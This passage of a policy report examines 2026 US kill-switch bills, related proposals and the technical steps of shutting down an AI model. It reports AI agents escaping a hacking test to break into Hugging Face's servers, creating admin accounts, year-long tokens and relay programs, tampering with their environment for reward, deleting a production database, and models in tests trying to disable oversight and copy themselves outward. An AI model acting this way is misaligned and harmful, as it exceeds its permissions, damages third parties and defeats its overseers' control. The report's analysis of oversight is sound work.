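This is the better of the two arguments, because the episode happened and the government had no tool made for the purpose. But Lieu's bill might not have supplied one. Researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5, but on the known facts no covered incident had occurred, so the secretary would have had no grounds for an order. The government might have turned to export controls anyway.

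Lieu also argues that AI agents are dangerous without being malicious. He says that his son, sent to buy milk with four dollars, would come home without it if the price had risen to five, and would not rob a bank for the difference. Lieu thinks an agent fixed on its goal lacks that common sense, and he cites one that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. He argues that a switch is not an exotic demand, since subways and jet skis have cut-offs and the government can recall cars and contaminated food. The comparison suits the bill quite well, which combines a cut-off that the maker must build with a recall that an official can order. However, an AI developer may not know where all of its agents are, unlike a subway operator tracking its trains.

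Several supporters presented the bill as good for business. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, argued that cars can go fast only because they have brakes. He predicted that developers who could shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers from those who couldn't. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build good kill switches, which weakens the case for requiring them. The case is stronger where the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, because customers have less reason to pay to protect strangers.

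Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, welcomed the bill as a step and said that the risk of extinction needed more work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, cited tests in which advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. MacKenzie announced that Carson's group had endorsed the bill in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. All the supporters that Lieu's office named are advocacy organisations rather than AI developers.

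### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's announcement presents the bill as a response to the attack, but a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of their hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this mismatch and adds that the bill covers systems companies offer to others, while one of the two models was unreleased.

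The outcome would depend on where a test ends. The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers, so CISA could argue that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that its agents were working on test questions the whole time. CISA's reading makes more sense, since nobody had agreed to let OpenAI test its models on Hugging Face, but a company facing a large fine would still have good reason to go to court.

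Even if CISA won that argument, the bill's effect would have depended on when OpenAI's 15 days to report began. A team at the company saw agents on the internet without permission in late May. If the period began then, the report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the attack, and CISA might have asked questions that OpenAI's managers did not. If it began with the monitoring alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI became aware only on July 19, when its staff began the real investigation, the report would have been due on August 3, thirteen days after the company told the public. The power to order a shutdown would have added little in that last case, because OpenAI was by then stopping the agents itself.

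Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection in public. The announcement refers to future incidents of a "deployed" model going rogue, which suggests that the sponsors had released products in mind. Lieu opens his op-ed with the escape from the test and presents the bill as the remedy, but does not mention the exclusion. The draft predates the disclosure of the attack, which may explain the wording, but the sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill.

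Excluding some tests makes sense. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, so it is useful to find that a model hides an ability or resists shutdown in the laboratory, as in the findings Chaudhry cited. If every such finding required a federal report and could lead to an order, companies might test less. A narrower exclusion would still avoid this. It could cover whatever happens inside the test environment and end when a system reaches somebody else's computers. Congress would have to make that change. Roll Call reports that CISA would determine which incidents the bill covers, but the draft lets the agency revise only the definitions of the companies and the technology.

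### How it compares with Kennedy's bill

Under both bills, companies would build and hold the switch. Kennedy told the Senate that under his bill they would also decide when to use it, The Express Tribune reported, but the House bill would let the government overrule them.

| | AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the switch | The developer | The developer |
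| Who can order its use | The developer only | The developer, or the homeland security secretary after a covered incident |
| Scope | "Advanced" models sold in the US; no threshold reported | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Penalties | None reported | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
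| Incident reports | None reported | To Homeland Security within 15 days |

The reporting duty may be the more useful of the House bill's additions. An official can overrule a company only after learning of a problem, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI itself took weeks to discover one.

### Where the bill stands

The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Moran was its only cosponsor when it was introduced, and no others appear in later coverage. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* is part of a public campaign for the bill.

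In August 2026, Lieu told CNBC that the bill had to pass that year because "advanced closed-weight models", whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On November 9 he said Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, when Kennedy had predicted that no AI bill would get through.

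On November 18 House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. As a leader in the majority, he can do much more for the bill than he could as a member of the minority.

The bill may also become part of a larger negotiation. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for frontier developers. As introduced, it would also bar states from adding new requirements on audits, incident reporting and openness about risks. Lieu accepts that federal rules can override weaker state laws but would reject a bill that stops states from going further. On November 19, Trahan outlined a version that would let states go further, but no bill text has followed. The draft AI Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state law, so states could impose stricter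 shutdown duties.

Lieu is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could absorb the kill switch or compete with it for Congress's time. Like Kennedy's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act will expire on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

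## The case against requiring a switch now

### Paul's objections

On the Senate floor, Rand Paul objected mainly to how far Kennedy's mandate might reach. He warned that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical applications. According to The Express Tribune, he asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis".

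Kennedy had described a duty on anyone selling "an advanced AI model", which leaves Paul's question open. Software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations might run on a frontier model that the software company rents from a developer. If the duty fell on both companies, many firms that have never trained a model would have to build and maintain a switch. If it fell only on the developer, the software company and the doctor wouldn't have to build one, but the software would still stop working whenever the developer shut the model down.

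Paul also thought Congress was acting before it understood the technology. According to Anadolu Agency, he said that haste could kill innovation and set AI back by decades. That much damage is hard to believe, because a developer that keeps its model's weights private might be able to comply using controls it already has. A mandate on every product built on a model could do more damage, so the strength of Paul's warning depends partly on whether the bill is as broad as he feared.

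According to the same Turkish account, Paul warned about open-ended government power over a shutdown device. Kennedy's bill would not create that power. Paul may have been thinking of what a later Congress or agency could add. More likely, he said "open-ended mandate", and "mandate" was translated with a Turkish word that can also mean "authority".

The next day, Paul told reporters that regulating something so pervasive would require hearing from people in the industry and debating how the rules should work. He said it would be "crazy" to come to the floor and regulate a whole industry in a single day, according to Fox News. His objection was reasonable, since no committee appears to have examined the bill. Bolt (2026) also thought Paul was right to object, in a Townhall commentary titled *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

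Critics of a mandate often run together three objections that need different answers:

- **This bill is too vague.** An amendment could fix that. The House bill covers only very expensive systems from companies with large AI revenues, so it would not make a doctor build anything.
- **Any mandate is premature.** On this view even a well-drafted bill should wait, because Congress does not yet know what to require.
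- **A switch makes things worse.** Better drafting would not help if the mechanism itself is dangerous, and further study might only confirm the danger.

Paul's question about doctors concerns the bill's vagueness, and he also objects that it is being rushed. A senator could accept both objections and still vote for a narrower bill a year later.

### The study committee

Paul proposed replacing the mandate with a bipartisan committee that would have studied the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy objected that another study would mean delay.

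By accepting the offer, Kennedy would have given up his proposed mandate for little in return. Press accounts mention no deadline for the committee and no promise of a vote on its recommendations. Congress had already studied AI through a bipartisan House task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, which published a long report in December 2024. That report covered AI policy in general, so a committee on superintelligence would not simply have repeated its work. But no law on AI development had followed, so Kennedy had good reason to doubt that another report would lead to one.

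Within a few months, a committee could have learned how long each developer takes to stop a model, who can give the instruction, and which hospitals or utilities would lose a service they need. Congress would write a better law if it knew these things. The committee would have found it much harder to establish whether a superintelligent system would resist a shutdown, because none existed to examine. Waiting for a firm answer could mean waiting until somebody builds such a system, and Kennedy wanted the switch in place before then.

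CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an op-ed against the House bill, gives a more concrete reason to wait. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI systems and develops standards for them, had not finished its security standards for AI agents. Without agreed standards, companies would have to guess what counts as an adequate switch, and inspectors would have little to check it against.

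This makes the timing objection more persuasive by showing what is missing and roughly when the wait could end. Congress could still pass a law now and have the duty take effect some months after the standards appear. The House draft gets this order wrong, since its binding rules are due three months before its voluntary standards.

### The switch as a danger of its own

A group of lawyers and technologists made a different argument in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner op-ed published on July 29, 2026. They asked readers to imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States while planes are in the air and is now trying to take down the electricity grid. It has changed the passwords on its own servers, so the people trying to stop it can't get in.

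They think such scenarios suit science fiction but are a poor basis for policy. In their view, a kill switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about, and would create new risks for infrastructure that the economy depends on. In their own scenario, an AI locks its operators out of their servers. Such an AI could probably also lock them out of a shutdown mechanism that runs on those servers. The switch might then fail in the emergency it was meant for, and attackers could target it the rest of the time.

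One argument against requiring a switch is that it adds danger. To stop a model quickly, a company needs a command that reaches every machine running it. Somebody must have the authority to give that command, whether through a password, a physical key or the approval of several managers. An attacker who steals or fakes this authority can cut off every customer at once. So could an employee with a grudge, or an official who misreads an incident and orders the company to shut down a harmless system.

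The damage from a false command depends on what relies on the model. CyberScoop's op-ed points to AI agents becoming part of banking, online commerce, power grids and water systems. If a bank and a water company used the same model, one false command could disrupt both at once, even if each had secured its own network well. Every hostile government would also learn from the law that the largest American developers must have a shutdown command.

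Amendments that answered Paul's complaint about vagueness by specifying a fast and complete shutdown could increase the security risk. A shutdown that takes twenty engineers an afternoon is too slow for an emergency, but it is hard to hijack. If the switch worked in seconds, the company would have hardly any time to notice that the command was false.

The CyberScoop op-ed's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) developed in 1993 to encrypt voice and data while giving the government a guaranteed way to read the messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a serious flaw that let users forge the data field that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The op-ed is misleading when it says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the government's backdoor. Clipper is a better example of a mandated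 control that might have failed when officials needed it than of outsiders taking one over.

Another difference, which the op-ed concedes, is that Clipper put the confidentiality of messages at risk, whereas a kill switch affects the availability of a service. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause an outage, perhaps a very harmful one, but that control would not give them the model's weights or its users' data.

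Supporters of a mandate can reply that much of the danger already exists. Developers that run their own models have administrator accounts that can stop them, and those accounts are worth attacking whether or not Congress passes a law. In June, Anthropic disabled two models for all users worldwide within hours, according to a letter from five senators in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement describes a duty to "maintain the technical capability" to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, and most large developers already have that capability.

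The House bill also would not require a backdoor, which lets someone other than the owner into a system. The homeland security secretary would send the company an order, and the company's own staff would carry it out without giving the government access. The secretary could issue a mistaken order, and it would stay in force while the company asked for reconsideration. Kennedy's bill avoids that risk by leaving the decision to the company.

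Companies are also building these mechanisms without a mandate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe cases. Autonomous shutdowns would remove the person who might catch a mistake, so the hazard the critics describe could grow even if Congress does not act.

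This reply answers only part of the problem. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. A law that demanded a complete shutdown within minutes could push companies to build a central shutdown control. They could make it safer by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, keeping the credentials where the model cannot reach them, and stopping the system in stages so that someone can reverse a false command. Each precaution would make the shutdown somewhat slower or less reliable.

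On balance, the hazard is a good reason to set security requirements for the switch and to be careful about demanding speed. It is a weaker reason to let each developer decide whether to have one, because a developer that runs its own model will have powerful administrator accounts either way. The case for leaving that decision to developers would be stronger if the law forced them to create remote control over copies running on customers' machines, where there might be none today.

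Both op-eds support other ways of regulating AI companies. The Washington Examiner writers want rules focused on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. CyberScoop's op-ed favours mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear legal liability. These critics may want such rules quite soon, so they agree only partly with Paul, who wanted a study first.

CyberScoop's op-ed also criticizes the drafting of the House bill, arguing that it excludes incidents during red-teaming, gives the cybersecurity agency CISA too much discretion, and measures danger poorly by using revenue and computing power. The complaint about red-teaming implies that the bill should cover more, which fits poorly with the claim that its central mechanism is dangerous.

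### What the White House wanted

President Trump's position changed during 2026, at least in tone. In April, cybersecurity experts were warning that Anthropic's new Mythos model could make complex cyberattacks much easier and threaten banks that rely on old technology. Fox Business asked Trump whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch", and he answered, "There should be" (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026, *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks*, Reuters). The question was leading, and his short answer included no proposal.

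On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a White House official said Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). Trump became more hostile to new rules in September, when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. On September 13 he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but didn't specify any, and said he did not want to lose America's lead to China (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)).

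By the next day Trump had written on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports that he criticised Dario Amodei by name and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also called people who warn about AI's harms "treasonous", according to Walker (2026) in *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself*. The following week he said that robots would not attack humans any time soon, Raw Story reports in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). A day later he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised that the United States would keep racing to lead the world in it, writes Datoc (2026) in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*.

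But Trump did not dismiss the idea of stopping a dangerous system. In another remark that Axios quotes, he said people would "always have something to stop them", and described it as "a little gear". This does little to support his opposition to rules. If such a mechanism will always exist, a law requiring it should be easy to obey, and if it won't, his reassurance is unfounded.

His statements would be consistent if he wants the government to be able to stop AI but would rather rely on the president's judgement than on a statute. A president can act faster than Congress and can adapt to a new threat. But relying on a president's judgement does not ensure that companies have a working shutdown mechanism, and a later president may judge differently.

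Other Republicans in Washington shared his view of the September alarm. In *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, Lower (2026) wrote for the conservative site RedState that party leaders called the fearmongering a political hoax and urged calm and dialogue. She described a "happy consensus" among Republicans, although one Republican senator blocked another's AI bill that week.

Calling the alarm a hoax is also too broad. Forecasts of human extinction are open to dispute, but both OpenAI and the company its agents attacked have described the July attack in detail. A legislator could reject every prediction about superintelligence and still want developers to be able to stop agents that are breaking into other people's computers.

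### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The administration's policy on dangerous models relied on voluntary review before release. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but pulled back because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). His concerns included the length of the review period. On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

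The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the process. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting other national security officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government can then assess the model's abilities and share its findings with the developer.

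Developers don't have to take part in the review of frontier AI models under President Trump's order, and a separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The voluntary review fits the timing objection fairly well, because officials can learn what the models do before anyone writes binding rules, and the agencies can revise the process without waiting for Congress. The NSA may also recognise dangerous hacking abilities that a company's own testers would miss.

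But a review and a kill switch apply at different stages. A review might persuade a developer to delay a release or fix a weakness. It does not stop a model that misbehaves later, and the order does not require the developer to have a way to stop one. A review also might not cover a model until the developer plans to release it to the public. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July, so a review before release could have missed it. An administration could keep the review and also support a switch.

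The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order imposes no formal obligations, but says the government could use the early-access process to impose "soft mandates". A company that wants federal contracts or fears export controls might find it hard to decline an invitation from the NSA. This pressure could make the review more effective, but it would weaken the claim that the administration had spared companies regulation.

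Two supporters of the order, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed government access to models and asked Congress to make it mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Both later backed the House kill switch bill, so they evidently did not see a review as a substitute for a switch.

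Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner criticised the administration's approach on August 4, three days after the deadline for designing the review. Gillibrand's office said basic questions remained about carrying out the order. The senators asked what standards the administration used to decide that a model threatened national security, and what legal powers it relied on to restrict access. Their main example was the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which resulted from export controls rather than the review. They said even a justified intervention could do harm if companies could not understand or predict it.

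In their letter, the senators also cited competition with China as a reason for clearer rules. They warned that businesses might switch to Chinese models if American ones could suddenly become unavailable while the alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. Trump had used the same rivalry to argue against regulation. The senators have the better argument where the government is already intervening, because a company then bears the burdens of regulation without knowing the rules. But they asked for a "clear public framework" and did not endorse a kill switch. Kennedy's bill would not have provided that clarity, because it had no reported threshold or test.

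## The case for going further than a switch

A kill switch does nothing until somebody uses it, and by then the system may already have done damage. Some legislators and advocacy groups want the government to step in earlier. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make companies submit advanced systems to federal testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would forbid anyone to build superintelligence.

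Both proposals reflect doubt that people will notice danger in time. In July, OpenAI's real investigation began ten days after its agents first broke into another company. Some harm also outlasts a shutdown. If a model has helped someone design a biological weapon, that person still has the design after the model is turned off.

On September 16, the day Kennedy went to the Senate floor, at least eighteen organisations asked the Senate's leaders for more than a switch. In a letter published by Brad Carson's group, ARI (2026), they called for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models. Several signatories, including the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute, had supported the House kill switch bill, but the letter does not include a shutdown mechanism among the safeguards it describes as the minimum.

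ControlAI's Connor Leahy, who had welcomed the House bill as a step, also wanted more. These positions are consistent because a shutdown law would help with systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would also let a company build a superintelligent system as long as the company could turn it off. Anyone who doubts that such a switch would work has reason to want a law that applies before the system exists.

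### Compulsory testing

Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the Senate on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems, which the bill defines by the computing power used to train them. The department has long experience of classified work because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

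Participation would be mandatory for anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including a company preparing to start a training run. This could include a business that heavily altered someone else's open-weight model. On request, developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about its design and training.

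Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties. The bill counts any release outside the developer's custody, including publishing its weights, as deployment. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

This is much weaker than a licence. The bill sets no standard a model has to meet, and the department could only recommend containment measures. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model was likely to escape human control, and release the model anyway.

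The gap follows from the sponsors' stated purpose, which is to get test results that Congress can use when it writes permanent rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a plan covering standards, licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is closer to Rand Paul's idea of studying the problem first than its penalties suggest, except that officials would examine the models themselves and companies could not decline.

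The bill might have exposed the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, since government testers could have seen agents tampering with their surroundings to earn a reward. It is less clear that the testers would have examined OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The bar on deployment would not have affected the prototype, and OpenAI could have argued that it had not built the model for commerce.

Testing also carries risk. The July attack began during a test, so an Energy Department evaluation of hacking ability would need better containment than OpenAI had. If the department held a copy of the weights, it would also have to protect that copy, which the developer's kill switch might not reach. These are reasons to test carefully, but they also weaken the idea that a model is dangerous only after release.

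Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that Congress should require evaluations earlier, during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also wanted companies to preserve agents' chains of thought so that investigators could follow what the agents did and why. His proposal fits the events of the summer better than a check before release does.

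### Later versions of the testing idea

Hawley and Blumenthal revived their bill after the summer's incidents. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." An outline from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department programme of the same name in a much larger bill that also covers children's online safety.

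On September 29, Hawley announced a second approach, a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Liability, like a switch, takes effect after something has gone wrong, but companies have a reason to be careful beforehand if they might have to pay for the damage.

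Much would depend on the word "reckless". A victim of the July attack could point to the warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and OpenAI could answer that its managers had not understood them. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind.

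A separate group of Senate negotiators has considered letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a power that S. 2938 lacks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on their draft, which would apply to certain models the government judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Companies would also owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. They had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. But Thune controls the Senate's floor time and S. 2938 is in Cruz's Commerce Committee, so their draft had better-placed backers than Hawley's bill.

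### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's two definitions of a banned system. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second is one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The ban on building or deploying either kind would be permanent.

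The bill would also immediately pause work on less capable but still advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Neither step has a reported deadline, so a president slow to fill the department or a Congress slow to fund it could prolong the pause indefinitely.

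After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). S. 2938 stops short of requiring such a licence.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. According to Sanders and Casar's outline of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, "like subverting shutdown commands", and the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers would thus have to remove a system's ability to defeat a kill switch before releasing it, whereas Kennedy's bill, as reported, would only require them to install the switch.

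Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face forced dissolution, informally called the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors argue that the companies have already accepted the principle. In their announcement, they cite past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and complain that none has taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had held back its largest planned training run after the July attack, although it did so voluntarily and could decide to resume.

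The same problem affects a newer promise, a White House commitment to "layers of controls and audits" that AI executives signed on September 29. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the next day's hearing that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Some employees of AI companies also want the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also backed the bill, speaking only for himself, but no company joined them in endorsing it.

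### Defining superintelligence and policing a ban

The sponsors' first attempt at a definition shows how hard it is to write one. Their September 3 outline of the ban covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the outline's wording might have banned Astra.

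The later wording, which requires a system to beat humans in most domains, is narrower but still open to dispute. The outcome depends heavily on whether the system is compared with an average person or a leading expert. It also depends on how domains are counted, because a regulator could count mathematics as one domain or as fifty. The problem with the second definition is that nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

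Casar proposes acting on those lesser abilities. He pointed to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to monitor. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people in some settings, so a ban on systems with that ability could cover much of what companies sell today.

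Enforcing a ban also requires detecting violations. Developers cannot always predict what a training run will produce, so a company might learn that a system is illegal only after building it. The pause is easier to police because a company can calculate how much computing a run will use before starting it, and very large runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But a fixed threshold would become less useful as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. Hawley's bill addresses this by requiring the energy secretary's plan to account for more efficient training methods.

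The most important parts of the Sanders bill in practice are therefore the pause and the approvals that follow it. If those worked, the department would have a chance to stop a dangerous project before anyone had to decide whether the result was superintelligent.

### Foreign developers

Opponents of strict rules most often point to China. At the September 30 hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that the United States had to stay competitive with China. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

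This objection has less force against S. 2938, since a company could release its model as soon as it met its duties to the testing programme. The bill would also apply to anyone deploying an advanced system in American commerce, including, in principle, Chinese companies. But collecting a fine from them would be difficult, and Americans could still download Chinese open-weight models, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

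It is a much more serious problem for the pause. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Washington could do the same with Beijing. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. But Sanders would pause American development before negotiating, whereas Reagan kept his missiles until Gorbachev signed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a pause on those terms.

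Much of the disagreement is about whether a superintelligent system would obey the country that built it. Trump's remark assumes that it would, in which case a ban in one country could give another a decisive advantage. Sanders says such a system could act independently of human control, and if so, building it first would not be an advantage. But an American ban would not protect Americans from a system built in China, so even on Sanders's view, an international agreement is essential.

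### Whether broad bills can pass

Cappelletti thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some allies also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Kennedy had kept his own bill narrow because he thought Congress could not pass a broad AI law before the midterms.

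Yet Kennedy's bill failed as well, and S. 2938, which has a Republican sponsor and asks for much less than a ban, did not get a vote in its first year. Being narrow helps a bill only if enough senators want to act at all, and a narrow bill may do little even if it becomes law. A senator who thinks the danger lies in building superintelligence could reasonably prefer a bill with a small chance of preventing that to one that is more likely to pass but wouldn't prevent it.

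Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by setting federal rules for frontier developers without banning superintelligence or imposing a pause. Trahan told Nextgov that she wanted standards that "balance innovation and safety". The bill's limits on state rules conflict with the September 16 letter, whose signatories wanted states to remain free to go further.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records no action on S. 2938 after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it a year later. The Sanders and Casar bill did not yet have a number when they unveiled it, and no committee vote on it has been reported since. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act still had no text. All three bills will expire when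 this Congress ends. Solender reported that before the election Ted Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House, which they have now done. The sponsors could make their case to such a committee, although select committees often can investigate a subject but cannot send bills to the floor.

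## Can an advanced AI model be reliably shut down?

The kill switch bills assume that a developer can stop its own model, which is usually true if the model runs only on machines the developer controls. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) and adds, "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks a global cut-off would be almost impossible. The difficulty depends mostly on how many machines are running the model, who owns them, and whether anybody knows where they all are.

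### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose an AI agent running on its developer's servers starts breaking into another company's network. A person or a monitoring program has to notice the intrusion, and someone has to identify the model and job responsible. Someone with authority then has to decide whether to stop that job, every job that uses the model, or all of the developer's models.

Engineers shut down a model by stopping inference. The model's weights are a file, which does nothing by itself. Servers load copies of it into memory and use them to calculate the model's output a few characters at a time, while separate software turns some of that output into actions, such as running a command. An engineer can end these processes without the model's cooperation, and the agent then stops in the middle of whatever it was doing.

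Stopping inference does not undo what the agent has already set up, so the developer must also revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let it into other systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several things that agents created in the weeks before and during the July attack, including two administrator accounts in OpenAI's shared software, access tokens valid for a year, and relay programs on Hugging Face's site that passed on the agents' internet traffic. Accounts and programs like these can outlast the agent that made them, and another agent or a human attacker could use them.

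The developer also has to account for every copy of the weights, or somebody could load the model again. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the prototype that did most of the damage.

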